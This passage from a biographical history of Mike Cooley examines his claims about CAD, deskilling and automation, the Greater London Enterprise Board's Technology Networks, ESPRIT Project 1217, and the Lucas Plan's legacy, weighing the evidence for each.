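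Cooley based much of this on a sharp contrast between people and machines. In the speech he called people slow, inconsistent and unreliable but "highly creative", and machines fast, consistent, reliable and "totally non-creative". *The integration of computer aided industrial design into the design process* attributes a milder version to him, from 1988, in which computers are best at calculation and people at recognising patterns and making intuitive leaps. Neither version holds after 2026, when AI systems solved several well-known open problems in mathematics. This weakens Cooley's case where it relied on people being the only creative partner, but it does not settle who should decide what to make. Training also remains a problem. In *The Centaur and the Minotaur*, Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew report that junior designers are losing the work through which they develop judgement.

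### The numbers in the speech

Cooley said that a computer could force up a designer's rate of decision-making by 1,800%, which, taken literally, means nineteen times the original rate. He added that creativity fell by 30% in the first hour of such work and by 80% in the second, after which people were "shattered". He named no study for either claim, and their source remains untraced, so nobody can tell what the researchers counted as a decision or how they measured creativity. Trushell found that most operators became noticeably less efficient during long sessions, and recommended a limit of two to two and a half hours. That finding supports Cooley's general point that the work was exhausting, but not his percentages.

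Cooley also said that researchers had found the ages at which different professions did their best work: 24 or 25 for mathematicians, 26 or 27 for theoretical physicists and 34 for mechanical engineers. That put him, at 47, thirteen years past his peak. He objected to the use of these ages to justify a "careers de-escalation" for older staff. No source has been traced for the peak ages either, but a possible lead is Rader and Wingert's quotation of him saying in 1976 that a CAD conference had seen graphs of older designers' declining status and salaries. If the peak ages came from graphs like those, they showed how employers treated older designers, not necessarily how well those designers worked.

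Cooley said that a recent report by the European Economic Community (EEC) contained talk of 20 million people out of work in its member states by 1988. The actual figure that year was about 15 or 16 million, even though Spain and Portugal had joined the EEC in the meantime. Unemployment had still risen since 1981, but recession and tight economic policy probably explain more of the increase than automation does.

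Cooley reasoned that productivity would grow faster than demand. He said that making a given amount of telephone switching equipment had once taken 26 workers, that early electronics would cut this to ten, and that it would soon take one. Nobody could expect the industry to sell 26 times as much, he argued. That is probably true of telephone exchanges, but displaced workers can find jobs in other industries. Cooley himself noted that the share of Americans employed in farming had fallen from 86% in the early 1800s to 4%, and most people who would once have farmed now did other work.

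### What happened in CAD offices

In *Architect or Bee?*, Cooley listed fourteen effects he expected CAD to have on a design office. Trushell tested them in two Scottish architectural practices, Reiach and Hall in Edinburgh and Computer Graphic Design in Glasgow.

| Trushell's finding | Effects that Cooley expected |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Shift work and overtime; working methods arranged around the machine; the system overriding the designer's judgement (to a limited extent); over-specialisation; faster pace; more stress; knowledge going out of date |
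| Denied | Alienation from work; design losing touch with the real world; deskilling; job insecurity; growing union membership and militancy |
| Mixed | Less creativity; less control over the working environment |

Trushell "largely denied" deskilling because the architects did almost all their designing away from the computer, so the finding is only weak evidence against Cooley's claim. The architects did lose their skill in drawing by hand. When they designed at the screen, the computer's speed left them less time to think and some of the work suffered, much as Cooley had predicted.

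The two practices differed on the computer's effect on creativity because they used different software. Reiach and Hall's system could not draw skewed grids and made curves out of short straight lines, so its users felt restricted. The Glasgow system handled difficult geometry well, and its users felt freer than before. Neither firm had dismissed anyone because of the computer, although both needed fewer people for the same work.

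Trushell wanted to show that CAD could benefit everyone involved in construction. He also let his interviewees comment on his drafts, and they had him replace words such as "crisis" with gentler ones. He still concluded that the changes to architects' daily work were, on balance, to their disadvantage, which makes the conclusion more convincing. But two architectural practices are a small sample, and neither resembled an aircraft company with a drawing office and a factory.

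Rader and Wingert had looked at engineering companies, but only 14, in a pilot survey they considered too narrow to report in detail. They thought that CAD with interactive graphics could intensify work by speeding up its steps and giving the designer more information at once. People in the companies often told them that the work had become more abstract. But the effects depended heavily on how each company organised its work, so Rader and Wingert preferred to speak of "mechanisation" and to keep "Taylorism" for jobs that managers had made narrow and rigid. Mental work could be narrow and repetitive without a computer, and replacing such work did not deskill a designer. One car manufacturer, for example, had once employed large groups of young women with little schooling just to do vibration calculations by hand.

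They also reported a much larger survey by Werner Dostal (1978) of how computers had changed white-collar jobs in German industry. The need for professional education had risen in 1,063 jobs and the need for experience in 1,467, while each had fallen in fewer than 100. Mental strain had risen in 4,217. Dostal covered office computing in general, so his figures are limited evidence about CAD, but they fit the pattern in Trushell's practices. Cooley was largely right that computers would make work faster and more stressful, but the evidence for a general loss of skill is much weaker.

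Many employers were buying CAD because they could not find enough draughtsmen. Malcolm Sabin of the CAD Centre told Rader and Wingert that the shortage meant there was no danger of redundancies. Cooley agreed that there was a shortage but said companies had created it deliberately to make the new technology easier to introduce. John Hillier of the Council for Science and Society attributed it to employers cutting apprenticeships whenever the economy turned down.

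### The Right Livelihood Award

Jakob von Uexkull, a Swedish-German writer and stamp dealer, founded the Right Livelihood Award in 1980 to support practical work on problems he thought the Nobel prizes neglected, such as poverty and environmental damage. Cooley received the award in 1981 for the theory and practice of his approach to production. He accepted it as an honour to the workers at Lucas Aerospace and promised to spend all the prize money on developing the kinds of products he had described in his speech.

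## London technology director, European adviser and academic, from 1982

In May 1981 Labour won control of the Greater London Council (GLC), the elected authority for the whole city, and Ken Livingstone became its leader. In its manifesto, the party had praised the Lucas Aerospace stewards and promised money and premises to workers with similar ideas. To carry out this promise, the council created the Greater London Enterprise Board (GLEB), which invested in firms to save or create jobs. Cooley, who had just lost his job, became director of its technology division.

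Gill says that Livingstone's administration invited Cooley in 1981. Palmer, who worked with him at GLEB, wrote in *Municipal Enterprise and Popular Planning* (1986) that the council set up the board in 1983, so the invitation may have come well before the job existed.

The GLC was GLEB's only shareholder but made it a separate company to escape some of the legal limits on how councils could use money. Most of the funds came from the rates, the local property tax. As Rustin explained in *Lessons of the London Industrial Strategy* (1986), the council revived a neglected law that let it charge a 2p rate (2 pence per pound of a property's official rental value) for almost any purpose. The council also used its pension funds for loans or as security.

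GLEB bought shares in businesses, lent to them and invested in property. It asked firms that took its money to adopt "enterprise planning", which gave workers a say in the main decisions through their unions. By mid-1985 it had backed more than 100 enterprises, most with fewer than fifty employees.

### The Technology Networks

GLEB set aside £4 million for five Technology Networks, workshops where Londoners could develop products with professional help. Thames Technet served south-east London and the London Innovation Network served the north-east. The other three specialised in energy, information technology and transport. Adrian Smith's *Socially Useful Production* (2014) gives a detailed history of the networks, based partly on GLEB's leaflets and interviews with people involved.

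A tenant with an idea for a better heating control, for example, could walk in off the street. Technical staff would help turn the idea into a design and provide training on the shared machine tools. The network could consult one of London's polytechnics, colleges that taught mainly technical and vocational subjects, for specialist knowledge. GLEB kept the workshops off campus because it thought residents would find a campus alienating. Representatives of unions, tenants, community groups and colleges oversaw the workshops.

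Once a prototype worked, the network could patent it and add it to a "product bank". Community groups could use the designs freely, while profit-making firms were to pay royalties towards the workshops' costs. The licences were non-exclusive, so no firm could keep a design to itself. GLEB could also back a new co-operative to make the product.

People in the networks developed electric bicycles, small wind turbines, play equipment and devices for disabled people. Toys for schools and some computer equipment went into production locally, and investors in Germany and Italy backed an electric bicycle. One team designed controllers that saved energy in the large refrigerators at County Hall, the GLC's headquarters. The refrigerator manufacturers resisted the design because it reduced the need for their lucrative maintenance contracts.

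Many other prototypes got no further for lack of money. Starting production often cost more than GLEB could afford, and banks either were not interested or refused to finance a factory in London. Unlike the Lucas stewards, the networks also had to find customers themselves.

The energy network came to doubt that people needed new products. Its staff found that the technology for warmer homes already existed, but tenants lacked the money and political support to get it installed. They began surveying homes, assembling packages of energy-saving measures and campaigning for a "Right to Warmth". Tenants already knew their homes were damp, but the network's measurements gave them evidence that public authorities would accept.

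This fed a wider disagreement about whether products or outreach should come first. GLEB's managers worried that the networks would not survive unless they sold products soon, and thought a finished product was the best way to inspire other people. Hilary Wainwright, who led the GLC's Popular Planning Unit, and her colleague Maureen Mackintosh reported that network staff mostly put outreach first, believing it would eventually produce the real innovations. Pam Linn of Thames Technet complained that the boards GLEB appointed were full of technically experienced trade-union men, whose language and habits put off even women with technical qualifications. Her description fits Cooley and most of the Lucas stewards.

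The managers were right that a workshop with nothing to sell depends on its grant, and their grant was about to end. But the energy network could only discover what tenants needed by spending time with them. What users wanted is harder to establish. Smith admits in *Technology Networks for Socially Useful Production* (2014) that he found it much easier to learn the views of prominent activists and managers than those of users.

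### What the jobs cost

In July 1985, the Labour MP Tony Banks told the Commons that GLEB had created or saved 3,000 to 3,500 jobs (Hansard, 1985). He said the accountants Thornton Baker put the average cost at about £4,000 a job. The junior environment minister, Sir George Young, replied that other GLC councillors had calculated a cost of £17,000 to £22,000.

Banks also said that GLEB had received about £30 million a year for its first two years. Dividing £60 million by his job figures gives £17,000 to £20,000 a job, close to the critics' estimate. Palmer puts the two-year total at £40 million, probably because he left out £10 million a year in mortgage loans. His total would lower the cost to between £11,000 and £13,000 a job. The much lower figure of £4,000 may count only money that GLEB did not expect to recover from its shares, loans and property. If so, the true cost depended on what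 those assets were worth. Conservatives on the GLC claimed that bad property investments had cost ratepayers millions, according to the summary of a radio report that Learning on Screen lists as *GLEB costing ratepayers millions* (1985).

Young read out a letter in which London's chambers of commerce called for GLEB to be wound up. The London Boroughs Association wrote that the jobs were few and mostly short-term. Young also asked why GLEB would collapse without public money if its investments were sound. The question was fair, but a two-year-old fund investing in small firms could hardly be living on its returns yet. Ministers were also making its position worse by holding back money that the GLC had already raised. Banks said GLEB had abandoned about 20 projects with some 1,000 potential jobs as a result. A Hansard written answer of October 1985 shows that the government wanted firm promises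 of future funding from the London boroughs before it would consider releasing more.

GLEB's political opponents were not its only critics. In *Greater London Enterprise Board*, published in the journal *Local Economy*, Newman (1986) found substantial problems with municipal enterprise boards in both theory and practice.

Right Livelihood credits Cooley with setting up the London Business Village and says some 1,500 new jobs were created there. That is about half of all the jobs Banks claimed for GLEB. The 1,500 figure has no known independent confirmation and may include people whose firms moved there from elsewhere.

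Right Livelihood also says that the Product Bank, or Technology Exchange, listed 5,000 products and services and handled about 500 contracts a month in more than 70 countries. That would be about 6,000 contracts a year, more than the number of items listed, so "contracts" probably means enquiries. Smith confirms that the Exchange was a real business, which grew out of the networks and ran until 2002. It matched designs to firms looking for products and won support from the European Community and the United Nations. It also took commercial offers from around the world, so the 5,000 items were not all socially useful products from London workshops.

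The government abolished the GLC in 1986. GLEB survived under new management, and Cooley was still there the following year. Palmer thought the networks were perhaps GLEB's most important achievement and had expected them to survive too, but they declined without the GLC's money and political support. Some workshops carried on by selling training and services to private firms. Twin Trading, a fair-trade company that Cooley supported while at GLEB, had grown out of a GLC programme that brought visitors from developing countries to the networks.

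### ESPRIT Project 1217

In 1986 GLEB became the lead contractor for Project 1217 of ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology. The project was an attempt to build the kind of factory equipment that Cooley had been proposing. It dealt with computer-integrated manufacturing, in which linked computers handle design, production planning and the control of machines. The partners wanted a system that workers would control, whereas many engineers hoped that such systems would leave workers with as few decisions as possible.

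In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) wrote that nine partners in three countries were taking part, with £3.8 million from the Community over three years. The Danish teams worked on design, the Germans on planning and the British on machine control. Cooley argued that technology was part of culture, like music or language, and that Europe could develop its own kind, suited to skilled workers and smaller companies.

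In the same paper he gave an example of how a machinist and a computer could share control. A programmer normally describes the path of a cutting tool in symbols that stand for points, lines and surfaces. In "part programming by doing", which researchers in the United States had worked on in the 1970s, the machinist instead turns a crank or moves a joystick and watches on a screen as the tool cuts the workpiece. The computer converts those movements into instructions for the real machine. The machinist decides how to make the cut, and the computer does the measuring and repetitive work.

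Felix Rauner, Lauge Rasmussen and Martin Corbett, who worked on the project, applied the same principle to whole jobs. In *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work* (1988), they divided a job into six aspects and graded each from 5, the most restrictive, to 0, the freest. Designers and workers could then compare a proposed system with the two extremes:

| Aspect of the job | Level 5 | Level 0 |
|---|---|---|
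| Time | The system sets the pace | The workshop organises its own time and helps to plan production |
| Movement | The worker stays in one spot | The worker can move around the shop floor and beyond |
| Contact with others | Almost none | Close co-operation, much of it informal |
| Responsibility | A higher department controls the work | The group largely controls its own work |
| Skill | Simple physical dexterity | Planning and carrying out complex tasks |
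| Stress | Others decide the load | Workers help to decide the load |

The three researchers acknowledged that "human-centred" was ultimately subjective and that workers might want different things from the same system. They also repeated a warning from Rosenbrock, whose design software Cooley admired, that workers who test equipment in a laboratory do not face normal pay systems or deadlines and may behave differently because someone is studying them. The researchers therefore wanted users to take part for several years, not just in one or two meetings.

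According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the partners built a system that ran on personal computers linked by a factory network and used existing software wherever possible. At Rolls-Royce's Leavesden plant, they demonstrated a group of computer-controlled lathes with automatic handling equipment. The cable company BICC set up a small production cell for electrical connectors at a factory near Portsmouth. A site at the University of Bremen demonstrated scheduling software and a program that let people sketch a part by hand, discuss it and send it to a CAD system.

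According to CORDIS, the demonstrations proved that the approach was flexible and robust, and showed where human skill was more effective than conventional automation. It also warns that a company installing such a system would have to change its organisation, culture, training and finances significantly. But it gives no figures for output, cost, errors or skill, and some of the companies that ran the trials hoped to sell products based on them. The project is good evidence that such a system could work in a factory, but not that it worked better than ordinary automation.

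Smith found that this line of research contributed to machine tools that operators could program themselves, although managers still set their targets. Rasmussen later complained that researchers had come to focus on how people interact with computers and lost sight of the wider social aims of the Lucas Plan and the GLC.

### *AI & Society* and European advisory work

Gill, who ran a research centre at Brighton on the social uses of AI, spent 1985–86 at GLEB working with Cooley. Cooley sponsored a research trip to the United States, during which Gill had the idea for a journal called *Knowledge and Society*. Jamie Cameron of the publisher Springer suggested *AI & Society* instead, and kept Cooley's subtitle about human-centred systems. Cooley was founding chairman of the journal's board until 2016, when he was in frail health and the board asked him to become patron.

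Gill dates the journal's launch to July 1986, while Smith says it was formed in 1987. The first volume, which includes Cooley's paper, is dated 1987, so Gill may mean the date when Springer announced the journal.

In the paper, Cooley also sets out his view of AI, particularly expert systems, which are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. GLEB was developing one for family doctors that would show its assumptions and offer several possible treatments, so that doctor and patient would have to discuss the choice. Cooley thought that rules could capture a core of an expert's knowledge, but that the tacit knowledge, intuition and imagination around it "cannot or should not" be reduced to rules. AI systems that learn from examples have since weakened the claim that this cannot be done, because nobody has to write the rules down, but his objection that it should not be done still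 stands, since it concerns who makes the decision.

In 2016 Gill presented Cooley as warning that people who turn experience into data also turn judgement into calculation, and so become appendages of the machine. Gill linked this warning to big data and the risks of superintelligence, but Cooley did not make those links in his 1987 paper.

Palmer's Guardian obituary says Cooley was also a visiting professor at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST), where Rosenbrock worked. According to Right Livelihood, he helped found the International Institute for Advanced Research into Human-Centred Systems and was its president. He lectured widely, sometimes in German. SETU has published a translation of a lecture he gave in Bochum in November 1985 on whether environmental and medical technology could create jobs.

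In 1989 Cooley chaired a symposium of European and Japanese researchers, which led to joint work under a European Commission programme on "anthropocentric" technology, the Commission's term for human-centred. The Commission later invited him to chair the steering committee of its EU–India cross-cultural programme. This information comes from Gill, who organised much of the work himself, and it does not show how far Cooley influenced Commission policy.

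There is more independent evidence of the Lucas workers' influence in Scandinavia. Pelle Ehn co-ordinated Utopia, a project in which researchers and trade unionists explored computer technology that would extend workers' skills and control over their jobs. Smith quotes him writing in 1988 that the workers and engineers at Lucas Aerospace had "especially" influenced his tradition.

### Late books, archive and anniversary

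Cooley returned to deskilling in *Delinquent Genius: The Strange Affair of Man and His Technology* (2018). In a passage quoted in Palmer's obituary, he denied that machines must take over ever more human skill and wrote that the script "can still be rewritten". He also said he had used "man" deliberately, because technology had largely excluded women, with disastrous results. Linn had made a similar complaint about GLEB's boards three decades earlier. Michael D. Higgins, the president of Ireland, wrote a foreword. A collection of Cooley's writings, *The Search for Alternatives: Liberating Human Imagination*, came out in 2020, the year he died.

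SETU uses his papers in Waterford for teaching and for research on human-centred technology. In 2025 it presented the first Mike Cooley Award, which his family funds, to Julia Veber and Melisa Adigüzel. The two students from Bochum had spent six weeks cataloguing the collection and translating his German lectures.

On 21 November 2026, trade unionists, activists and academics met in Manchester to mark fifty years of the Lucas Plan. INDEP's announcement, *Lucas Plan 50th Anniversary Celebration* (2026), cited workers who were occupying a former GKN car-parts factory in Italy and making cargo bikes and solar panels. Dave King, one of the organisers, hoped the meeting would lead to a national network for socially useful production. In *This could be our moment!* (2026), he compared the spread of AI with the automation that Lucas workers had resisted in the 1970s.

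Elliott, who had advised the Lucas stewards, reported on the day in Renew Extra Weekly's *The Lucas Plan 50 years on* (2026). Surviving stewards spoke, and workshops covered AI, food, climate change and converting arms factories. Elliott noted that Labour was cutting defence spending in the 1970s but was now increasing it. That makes conversion harder to promote, because arms workers with secure jobs have less reason to ask for other work.
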